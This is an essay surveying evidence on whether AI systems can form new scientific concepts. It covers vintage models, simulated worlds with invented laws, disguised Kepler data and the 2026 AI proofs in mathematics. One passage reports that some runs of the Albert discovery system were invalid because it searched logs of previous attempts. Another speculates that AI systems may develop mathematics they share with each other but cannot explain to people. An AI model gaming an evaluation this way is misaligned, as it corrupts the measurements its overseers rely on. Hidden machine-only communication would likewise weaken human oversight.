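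The argument from missing prediction errors is the most persuasive part of Zahavy's case, but measurements weren't the only evidence of a problem with Newton's theory. In that theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, which special relativity doesn't allow. Zahavy accepts that a model might notice this kind of contradiction between theories. Inertial and gravitational mass also matched to one part in a billion, which Newton's theory didn't explain. A learner that prefers short explanations would gain by merging them. Zahavy replies that the simplicity of general relativity is clear only in hindsight, because the path to it led through messier equations, and that a learner that always preferred the simpler theory would have kept Newton's and added the hypothetical planet Vulcan. That seems right for a learner that takes only steps that look like improvements, but a search can be designed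 to tolerate ideas that get worse before they get better.

### Jumps without a body

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, agree that language models can't make such jumps but doubt that bodies have much to do with it. Their example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in lumps of size

$$E=h\nu,$$

where $\nu$ is the frequency of the radiation and $h$ is a constant. Nobody has ever felt an energy quantum. In their account, Planck was driven by a contradiction, because classical physics implied that a hot object should give off infinite energy at high frequencies. The history is less tidy than this. Planck first found a formula that fitted new measurements, then looked for a derivation, and introduced the lumps to make it work. Either way, the idea came from mathematics and data.

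They also summarise two other replies to Zahavy. Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later derived the equations of general relativity largely by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum theory and treating gravity as the effect of a particle. But Feynman already knew the equations he had to reach, so this is weaker evidence about discovery than about what the equations depend on. Farmer argues that some abduction consists of recognising that two separately developed structures are the same, which requires only a notation or diagram that shows what they share. The equivalence principle may be an example.

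*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a paper on automated discovery, examines eight episodes in which physicists formed new concepts while developing the Standard Model, their theory of elementary particles. In four of them, no measurement prompted the concept. Physicists introduced the property called colour, for example, because a known particle would otherwise have broken a rule of quantum statistics, and the charm quark so that certain unwanted reactions would cancel out. Experiments followed the mathematics by years or decades. According to the paper, one of the main limits of current discovery systems is that they justify new concepts by measurement and have no formal theory in which to prove theorems. The same four episodes are also evidence against the idea that new concepts have to come from raw sensation.

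Balani and Panda have their own theory of what is missing. They argue that a system will give up a basic assumption only if being wrong costs it something physically. If $\varepsilon$ is the size of its error and $E_{\text{cost}}$ the energy cost of an operation, they require

$$\frac{\partial E_{\text{cost}}}{\partial \varepsilon}>0.$$

A language model with fixed parameters doesn't meet this condition, because it does the same amount of work to write a word whether the word is right or wrong. In an experiment cited as evidence, a model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered every question about established results but only 17 per cent of those that required extrapolation. The spread of its word probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty, hardly changed between the two kinds of question.

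That experiment, like the SciPredict results, shows a model failing to detect when a task is beyond its abilities. It doesn't show that an energy penalty would help, which Balani and Panda list as a prediction for others to test. Errors also have consequences for AI systems outside the case they analyse. In reinforcement learning, a failed attempt changes the model's parameters, and when a proof checker rejects a step, the rejection becomes part of the model's next input.

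### Models from the past

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing this directly by giving an AI system everything people knew before 1911 and seeing whether it can produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (described in Zhang, 2026, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*).

Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a system given all the knowledge of 1910 would start with the idea that Zahavy thinks a language model can't have. It would need to do only the remaining part, which Zahavy thinks a model plausibly could. Success would still be astonishing, but it wouldn't refute the argument about abduction. A 1906 cutoff would test that argument better.

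A more formal version, the Einstein test, covers any major breakthrough. A committee of experts picks one without telling the system's developers, and assembles the knowledge that was available before it. The system learns from this collection, with some guidance towards the problems that puzzled scientists at the time. The guidance must not draw attention to clues that look important only in hindsight. If the system requests an experiment that was possible in the period, the experts supply the result. The system runs until it offers an answer or gives up, and the experts compare any answer with the historical one.

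Access to experiments makes this test much fairer than asking a machine to work out physics from a library. It is also expensive, and a single success could be luck, so the organisers would have to decide how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce. The test would show whether a machine can form a known concept that it has never read about. No test with a known answer can come closer to showing whether a machine can form entirely new concepts.

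Such a test requires a vintage model, a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest they knew of in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and the same amount of computing.

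They mention general relativity and several later inventions, such as the helicopter and Turing's theoretical computer, as possible tests, but the tests they report are easier. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. The descriptions were more surprising for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the effect levelled off. They also showed vintage models of several sizes some sample programs in Python, a language created decades after the models' training text ends, and asked them to write new ones. The vintage models did far worse than modern ones, though results improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, a model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and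 it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

Keeping later information out of the training text has proved difficult. Old documents can carry the wrong date or a modern introduction, and talkie has learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern software for reading scanned pages can also insert modern facts. When the researchers turned talkie into a chatbot, they used recent Claude models to rate its answers and hold practice conversations with it, so the version from before this stage would be better for a discovery test. A single footnote from a later edition of a textbook might spoil a physics test, though a leak about Roosevelt wouldn't.

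If a model like talkie failed to discover relativity, we would learn very little about whether machines can form new concepts. Its modern twin was trained on text about relativity and would probably still struggle with a hard new physics problem, so the vintage model's failure could come from weak reasoning. Poor data is another possible cause. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts reached only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent.

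A vintage model's failure to propose the key idea would be more informative if the model could run experiments and matched its modern twin on reasoning problems from its own period. It isn't clear that anyone can build such a model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train something like the original ChatGPT. That model would be far less capable than the systems that prove theorems today, and a cutoff before 1911 would leave less text. Success would be more informative than failure, as long as the researchers could rule out leaks and hadn't steered the model with questions they could ask only because they knew the answer.

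### Worlds with invented laws

Researchers can avoid old text by inventing laws of nature that no model can have read about. ARIA, a British research funding agency, did this with five simulated worlds, described in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). The worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules that would be completely atypical on Earth, and ARIA keeps the details secret to keep them out of training data.

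A system called Albert explores each world with three to six simulated instruments. It uses a language model in several roles. One proposes hypotheses and experiments, another picks which to test, and a third runs the experiment. The cycle repeats for up to 24 hours, until Albert submits its theory. With the best models available in June 2026, Albert found many of the rules:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
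|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | All five | Two |
| Ecology, genetics, physics | No more than three in each | No more than three in each |

Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and developers have released much stronger models since. But the scoring was generous. ARIA counted only the best of three runs and deducted no points for wrong rules, so a theory that listed many guesses could score well. Some early runs were also invalid because Albert looked through the logs of previous attempts.

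Zhang's harsher study tested models in three worlds. In the first, force equals mass times speed, not mass times acceleration as in reality. The second follows Aristotle's physics, and the third, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas. The models got 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and had to infer the rules, write them in a usable form, and predict what would happen in new situations. A run passed only if every required stage was right. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 runs in the first world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World.

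In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they reverted to real physics. This mistake would be easy to make in the first world, where pushing an object with a steady force for twice as long moves it twice as far. Under Newton's laws, an object that starts from rest would go four times as far. Someone who used Newton's laws by mistake would still be right that the object goes farther. When the models reviewed their own work, they reported no errors in at least two-thirds of the runs that contained an earlier error.

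Albert could run experiments for a day, while the models in Zhang's study had only a page of observations, which may explain part of the difference. Together the two studies make it hard to argue that language models can only find rules they have read about. They are weaker evidence about new concepts, because a model can state a strange law using ordinary ideas such as force and speed. ARIA is unsure whether critics are right that models can't invent new categories, and has asked other researchers for experiments that could settle the question.

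### Old discoveries in disguise

Disguising the problem is another way to stop a model from recalling a known answer. In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha simulated two planets orbiting a star at distances similar to those of Earth and Mars. The simulation produced 30 years of data like Tycho Brahe's, but about ten times as precise and with no gaps for cloudy nights. Panchekha then removed the labels and told ChatGPT Pro that the numbers came from a "nanocircuit" experiment with a simple, almost geometrical explanation.

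Over 67 minutes, the model tried combinations of circles, as ancient astronomers had, and then arrived at the equivalent of Mars circling a sun that itself circles the Earth. It found that the data lined up again after each Martian year, which had been Kepler's key insight, but it never found that the planets move in ellipses. Panchekha called the result "Copernican, but not Keplerian". When he later told the model that the answer involved two ellipses, it concluded after another 41 minutes that this was basically right.

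This was a single attempt, and Panchekha thinks that not telling the model the measurements were angles on a sphere may have made the task too hard. The model knew what an ellipse was, and even used one to describe the movement of the simulated pole star, so the failure can't have come from a missing concept. The model failed to pick the right idea from the enormous amount of mathematics it knew. Kepler had far fewer ideas to choose from, which may have been an advantage.

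*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tests whether a model with 20 billion parameters can recognise a reinterpretation, rather than invent one. A reinterpretation is a theory that makes the same predictions as its rival with less structure. The model saw two rival theories from each of five episodes and had to pick the reinterpretation. Three of the episodes were historical, such as Einstein's relativity against Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether, and two were made up. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. With the real names, the model was right 87 per cent of the time. After the researchers renamed everything, it was right 48 per cent of the time when it also saw how well each theory fitted the data and 53 per cent when it didn't.

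The model still got relativity right every time after the renaming, apparently because it recognised the formula. It seems to have relied more on recall than on judgement in these episodes. The model was small by current standards and there were only five episodes, so the result is mainly a warning about tests that use famous discoveries.

In another experiment from the same paper, the measurements contained a hidden term, $0.4\sin 3x$, and a language model had to suggest what was missing. It made eight suggestions in each of three runs, including $\sin \pi x$ and $\sin 3.7x$, but never $\sin 3x$. The test for good suggestions worked well and would have accepted the right term, so the weak point was the model's suggestions, even though the answer needed no new concept and ordinary curve-fitting might have found the 3.

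### Guessing beyond the data

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) try to use how often facts appear in a model's training data to calculate how much the model can discover. They start from the Good–Turing estimate of how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not on the list is about 20%. If every species on the list had appeared many times, there would probably be few left to find.

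The same reasoning applies to facts in training data. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how common different statements really are. Such a model should give true statements it has never seen a total probability of about $\hat\mu$, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of documents. But it can't exactly separate the true unseen statements from the false ones, so it gives some of this probability to false ones too. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this argument in 2024 to show that a well-calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts.

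Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that under the original assumptions the model could never discover anything either, because nearly all unseen statements are false and nothing marks out the true ones. They therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible, each with a chance between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training data, the expected share of the model's statements that are discoveries is then at most

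$$\beta\left(\hat\mu+\mathrm{CE}+\sqrt{\frac{3\ln(3/\delta)}{N}}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{CE}$ is the model's calibration error and $N$ is the number of documents. If $\hat\mu$ is 0.2, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the other two terms are negligible, no more than 10 per cent of what the model says can be new and true. Discoveries also come with errors. If the frontier statements that the model makes are true one time in ten, it will produce nine false ones for each discovery.

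To test this, the researchers trained two open models to propose chemical formulas with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, then checked whether the models could name materials added to a database after the training data ended. The more one-off examples the models saw, the more new materials they named correctly. The same happened with edits to DNA sequences. The effect remained when the researchers kept the number of different element combinations fixed, so variety alone doesn't explain it. It disappeared when the models trained on the same data three or five times, which made them less well calibrated.

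This is a useful result about filling gaps, but it has little bearing on new concepts, because the theorem assumes a fixed, finite list of possible statements. A new material is already on such a list because it combines known elements, but no statement about electrons was on any list before people had the concept of an electron. The limit also rises with the calibration error, so a model whose training has led it to guess more boldly than its data justify could exceed the limit for a calibrated model. Nine wrong guesses for each right one may be acceptable if a verifier can reject the wrong ones with little effort.

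### Concepts that people learned from a machine

AlphaZero, which never saw a human game, is the best evidence that a machine can form concepts that people don't have. Researchers had already found counterparts of human ideas, such as king safety, in chess programs. In 2023 Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked. According to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), they developed one procedure to find new concepts in the network and another to teach them to people, and tested both with four top grandmasters, who learned the concepts.

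This also fits Deutsch's claim that people can come to understand any idea a machine can have. But Schut and colleagues looked specifically for concepts that could be taught, so their study can't show whether AlphaZero has others that no grandmaster could learn. Four players are also a small sample. Anyone who agrees with Wolf about move 37 will say that the concepts only solve a problem people had already defined.

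A defender of Lerchner could similarly object that people defined the board, the pieces and a win, so AlphaZero never had to work out from raw experience what a bishop is. That is true, but the claim is now that a machine can form new concepts if it starts with some symbols and a goal. People don't start from nothing either, since Fodor's argument about built-in structure applies to them too.

The starting symbols also don't have to include everything that matters. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) describes a very simple reinforcement learner that develops abstract concepts, under a definition based on what the learner does, and uses them to cope with new experiences. The barrier would seem to rule out the ability named in the title. Critics can object that such a definition misses what they mean by a concept,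 especially if they think that having one takes conscious experience. But then the barrier implies nothing about what machines can do, because a machine could lack concepts in this sense and still discover a new particle.

The argument for a barrier holds up better for models that learn mainly from human writing, because they start with human concepts and mostly practise using them. The models in Decay World fell back on real physics, and the one that recognised relativity by its formula may have known little about why it was the better theory. These look more like strong habits than fixed limits, and they might weaken as developers train models more on the results of the models' own actions. How quickly that could work outside games depends partly on how long those results take to appear.

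Whether machines form new concepts also depends on what developers ask for. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus. It lists AI examples of the first two and puts a question mark under the third. The best-known early programs looked for explicit formulas, while later successes such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, give accurate answers without a theory that people can read. Shalyt and colleagues attribute this change to incentives, because developers have mostly wanted accuracy. Physicists could ask which of Newton's assumptions was wrong when his theory failed, but a predictor without explicit assumptions gives its developers none to check, so they train it again.

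They also say that AI systems might invent mathematics that the systems can share with one another but can't explain to people. It would then be hard to tell that a discovery had happened. They suggest looking for indirect signs, such as how much the new ideas compress a system's description of the world.

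## What do the AI proofs of 2026 show?

AI systems have clearly passed one of the three human ceilings, the limit of what people know. In 2026 they settled mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades, so the answers could not have been in their training text. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. Experts have studied only a few of the year's results closely enough to say whether they came from a wide search, a combination of known methods or a new idea.

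### Points one unit apart

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. In a large grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edges has four neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 25 equals both $5^2+0^2$ and $3^2+4^2$. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts those 12 points one unit away. Bigger grids allow distances with even more neighbours, but that number grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than the grid, with at most $n^{1+o(1)}$ pairs, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

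In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture false. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, checked the proof and shortened it to a few pages. Erdős's grid points can stand for complex numbers $a+bi$ with whole numbers $a$ and $b$. The model replaced this number system with a series of larger ones, each of which forms a regular lattice in a space of more dimensions. It took a limited region of each lattice and projected it onto the plane. In $f$ complex dimensions, the region has $n\le C^f$ points, and each has on average at least $b^f$ neighbours one unit away. The constants $b$ and $C$ are greater than 1 and stay the same as $f$ grows, so

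$$b^f=(C^f)^{\varepsilon}\ge n^{\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\log b}{\log C}>0.$$

The number of neighbours therefore grows at least as fast as a fixed power of $n$, which Erdős thought impossible. His conjecture was about growth, so any positive $\varepsilon$ refutes it. In the example that Alon and colleagues work out, $\varepsilon$ is about $6\times10^{-38}$, so $n$ would need about $5\times10^{36}$ digits for the formula to guarantee an average of even two neighbours.

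Most of the ideas in the proof already existed. Number theorists knew how to build the required series of number systems, and others had used such series to pack spheres and design error-correcting codes. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, describes the new step as a reversal of Erdős's approach. Erdős fixed the number system and used more and more prime numbers, whereas the model fixed the primes and let the number system grow.

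Will Sawin explains why people missed this. If you generalise Erdős's grid in the obvious way, by taking more points from some other fixed number system, you get exactly his bound again. Nothing suggests that the choice of system matters, so there is no reason to try a series of them. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited degree. He thought of letting the degree increase, but found the idea "very scary" because it often doesn't work out. Thomas Bloom adds that hardly anyone was trying to disprove the conjecture, since Erdős had so often said he believed it.

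The model worked without these inhibitions. According to Shankar, its written reasoning moved quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, mostly in search of a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the right one. He credits it with original and ingenious ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood is less impressed. She believes that the experts who wrote the *Remarks* could have found the counterexample with similar effort if anyone had given them a reason to look. Both could be right, because choosing where to look was a large part of the problem.

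Wood also complains that the model's paper left out closely related earlier work. If a human mathematician had done this, readers would assume that the person didn't know the work and had reached the ideas independently. But the model has probably read all of it, so it is hard to tell how much of the proof the model invented.

Timothy Gowers first heard about the result on a video call, misunderstood it, and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. A computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but he thought a proof would need a major new idea. His research group has a rough way to measure the difference. The difficulty of a proof is about

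$$2^k+t,$$

where $k$ is the number of bits in the hints that an expert would need and $t$ is the time the expert would then take to finish. An expert without a 20-bit hint could still try all million or so possibilities, but a 100-bit hint is out of reach of any such search. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs only short hints, the first of which is to look for a counterexample. He thinks a related theorem, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved by bringing unexpected tools into the subject, would need much longer ones.

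### A counterexample that fits on three lines

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn one point into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume near each point. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map has an inverse in some small region. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has an inverse everywhere, so no two points end up in the same place.

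In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that came from work with the company's model Claude Fable. It sends $(x,y,z)$ to the point with coordinates

$$\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
&y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
&2x-3x^2y-x^3z.
\end{aligned}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is $-2$ everywhere, yet the map sends both $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$ and $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$ to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. Anyone who can multiply polynomials can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

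Blind search would almost certainly have failed to find the counterexample. The mathematician Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the determinant of such a map could have more than 1,300 terms besides the constant, and here all of them cancel. Each of the map's three coordinates has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

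Tao retells a geometric explanation that mathematicians worked out after the announcement. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same cubic. The map from pairs to cubics therefore has no overall inverse. But a small change to a pair moves its roots only slightly. As long as the linear factor's root is separate from the other two, you can still tell which root came from the linear factor, so the map has an inverse nearby.

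That is nearly a counterexample, but the conjecture concerns maps from ordinary space, and the collection of pairs has a more complicated shape. Tao shows that one three-dimensional slice of the collection is equivalent to ordinary space. He can verify this by calculation but doesn't have a fully satisfying geometric explanation for it.

Factoring cubics is very old mathematics, so this again looks more like a new use of familiar material than a new concept. But the explanation came after the formula and doesn't show how Fable found it. The conjecture is also still open in two dimensions.

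### The Riemann hypothesis

Gowers's distinction between proofs and counterexamples didn't protect mathematicians for long. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that his zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. If this is true, the number of primes up to $x$, written $\pi(x)$, stays very close to a smooth estimate $\mathrm{Li}(x)$:

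$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{Li}(x)|\le c\,\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

for some constant $c$. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is wrong by no more than about 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written as about 17 million lines of Lean code. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step of a proof follows from basic logical axioms. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that two versions are unlikely to share a bug.

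A checker can't determine whether a theorem means what people think it means, but mathematicians had written the Riemann hypothesis in Lean before it was proved. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes how Lean users can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on, and the hypothesis had a "sorry" in place of its proof until November. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the existing statement, and separate checkers then validated the proof. The whole process took a day.

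Alpöge's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives some detail about who did what. Mathematicians had already used Stepanov's method, which relies on repeated roots, to prove a version of the hypothesis for polynomials instead of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats, so if every solution to a problem is a root ten times over, the problem has at most ten solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated roots by differentiating the polynomial, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

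Alpöge says that he directed the work towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, one of which was already new and surprising. Claude then supplied a series of steps that astonished him. He singles out one involving theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift imitates one repetition of a root, and to study the primes up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of $\sqrt X$ lifts, or a million lifts for primes up to a trillion.

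Experts disagree about how new the proof's ideas are. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford compares it with the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that OpenAI's model had proved on 6 October. He thinks the earlier proof used many things people had "toyed with" but never managed to put together, whereas the full proof seems at first glance to have "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much is deep new theory and how much is existing technique. Tao had said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A new connection looks closer to what happened, since the argument links prime numbers to elliptic curves and theta functions, but such a connection can be as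 hard to find as a new concept.

The human contribution was also larger than in the unit distance problem, where the model produced its proof in one attempt after OpenAI gave it the question. Alpöge had wanted to solve the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student, and he chose the direction. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had already shared a 900-page draft proof with other mathematicians, though it still has substantial gaps. If he can close them, mathematicians were closer to proving the hypothesis without AI than almost anyone thought.

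### Building on a machine's results

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had extended earlier mathematicians' work on the zeta function while trying. Alpöge's timeline of the successful attempt starts with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October and ends on 16 November. So one company's AI result seems to have helped another company's model reach a much bigger result within six weeks.

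*Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) documents a smaller case in more detail. An OpenAI model had written a number theory manuscript and a Lean version of it. A mathematician who had no part in that work directed Claude Opus 5.5 to rework the manuscript's argument to give explicit constants. The new formal proof reuses parts of the OpenAI code unchanged, and two independent checkers accept the proof. The mathematician posed the problem, chose to rely on the formal proof instead of the manuscript's text, and decided which checks to run. Claude did most of the rest, including much of the writing.

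This is literally bootstrapping, since further work started from a machine's output and nobody had to vouch for it. But a person still decided what was worth building, and many of these results also build on people's earlier research. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog, notes that a rival project by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster grew out of a programme started by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

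### Can people understand the proofs?

People made the unit distance proof easier to follow. The model's proof required many primes to split into factors at once in its number systems. Sawin saw that a single prime was enough, which let Alon and colleagues present the whole argument to readers who have taken a graduate course or two in number theory. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) followed the same month. Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample appeared a day after the announcement and uses little advanced geometry.

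The Riemann proof, which Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London helped to verify, is the hard case. He said mathematicians were in the ridiculous position of knowing that the proof was correct without knowing what it was. In HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, a collection of interviews from before the announcement, Daniel Litt says this could happen because a proof is badly explained, or because it is so complex that nobody could get through it in a lifetime. In the first case, mathematicians would set about working it out with help from AI.

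So far, this proof looks badly explained. The Czech site Root.cz reports in *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* that within five days of its release, a group at Anthropic working with Claude had cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, with a more readable version of about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then set out the main argument in 15 steps. A central idea is to build objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. A positive whole number divisible by 1,000 can't be smaller than 1,000, and the proof gets its estimates from a much more elaborate conflict between divisibility and size.

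There are also versions in ordinary mathematical language, one of 1,155 pages and another of 1,687. At five pages a day, a specialist could read the shorter one in under eight months. AI did much of the work on both, and no person has yet reviewed either completely. Siniša Slijepčević led a team in Zagreb that produced another readable account. He says in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that producing it required large amounts of AI, specially built tools and some knowledge of the mathematics. He also says that Alpöge admits to understanding only part of the proof.

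Nothing in the AI proofs suggests that there are ideas people can't have, which fits Deutsch's view of people as universal explainers. But attention does seem to be a limit, because a few weeks of machine work have given specialists months of reading, and hundreds of other results are waiting. If machines also explain the results, people may keep up with the main ideas while checking less and less for themselves.

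Some mathematicians think the Riemann proof adds little understanding. Tao, quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, said that they had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from it and compared it to strip-mining. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł similarly complains that mathematics is about why something is true, which this proof doesn't explain. Both judgements came early. Tao has also pointed out that the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, still has no conceptually clear proof decades after a computer checked its many cases. The Riemann proof already has a 15-step outline, so it may become easier to understand.

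### Is mathematics a special case?

On the more ambitious reading, these results show that a system can go beyond human knowledge without human examples of the answer. The models learned human concepts and methods, then used them to disprove conjectures that most experts believed, including Erdős's on unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture, which had stood since 1939. These disproofs are hard to explain as imitation. Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, expects the methods to work on "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI.

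The more cautious reading is that mathematics suits machines unusually well. The axioms already determine the answer, so a system needs no new measurements, a proof checker can reject its mistakes, and people had already stated the problems precisely. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* places the sciences on a scale from deductive to inductive and predicts that AI will move along it from the deductive end. Theoretical computer science, which is also entirely deductive, is next to pure mathematics on this scale, and AI produced several major results there within a few weeks.

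Computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave an example from his field in a November post quoted by Freedom Bunker (2026). Yupan Liu had proved with AI's help that a quantum computer questioning an all-powerful but untrustworthy prover can verify as much with two messages as with three or more. Aaronson wrote that this would have been one of the top results of 2025, but that he now had to remind himself it had happened. He compared the week to the start of a singularity, which he hoped would be limited to hard mathematics problems.

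The proof checker matters, but it can't fully explain the AI's success. The model produced the unit distance proof in one attempt, and people checked it by reading it. Verifiers may have played a part in the model's training, but it reached a correct proof of several pages without a checker correcting it along the way. This evidence is limited because we see mostly successes. Litt notes that the best autonomous results have come from running models through whole lists of problems, and Wood points out that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

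Checking proofs also used to take much more work. In 2024 Buzzard began a project of several years to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and planned to take for granted most of what mathematicians knew by the 1980s. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Claude finished the job in eleven days, with some 14 million lines of code. Lean was just as exact before, but AI reduced the work of translating an argument into a form Lean could check. Part of what makes mathematics special is therefore recent. AI might do the same for software, where tests and proofs also take a lot of work to write, but it can't do so for a clinical trial.

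Both readings fit what has happened in mathematics, so more theorems of the same kind won't show which is right. A more useful measure would be how often the models' proofs are correct before a person or program has checked them, on problems chosen in advance and with the failures published. A high rate would mean the models have judgement of their own that could carry over to subjects without a checker. If they are usually wrong and rely on the checker to find the rare success, the cautious reading is more plausible.

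Building theories is another test, this one within mathematics. No checker can determine whether a definition is useful or a conjecture is worth years of effort. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories too. If mathematicians began to organise their research around concepts and questions that a machine had proposed, exact verification could no longer explain AI's success in 2026.

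The clearest evidence would come from sciences where the reasoning is hard and only an experiment can confirm the answer. If AI systems' explanations in those sciences held up far more often than those of human experts, their success in mathematics would look like the first case of a more general ability. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens and failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That failure is weak evidence either way, because physicists have been failing at the same problem for decades.

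## How far can reasoning replace experiment?

Somebody has to observe a drug's effects, because they can't be derived from axioms as a theorem can. A machine could still get far ahead of human science without new experiments if people have drawn too little from the observations they already have.

Yudkowsky makes the boldest version of this claim in his parable *That Alien Message* (2008). The people in the story have an average IQ of 140, and one night the stars start to flicker in code at about one bit per second. Over a month and a half they receive some four million bits, which seem to be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. More pictures follow, ten years apart, though to the aliens who sent them they are successive frames of a film. Physicists spend the decades between pictures working out what laws could govern the objects, and by the fifth picture their predictions are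 almost exactly right.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely.

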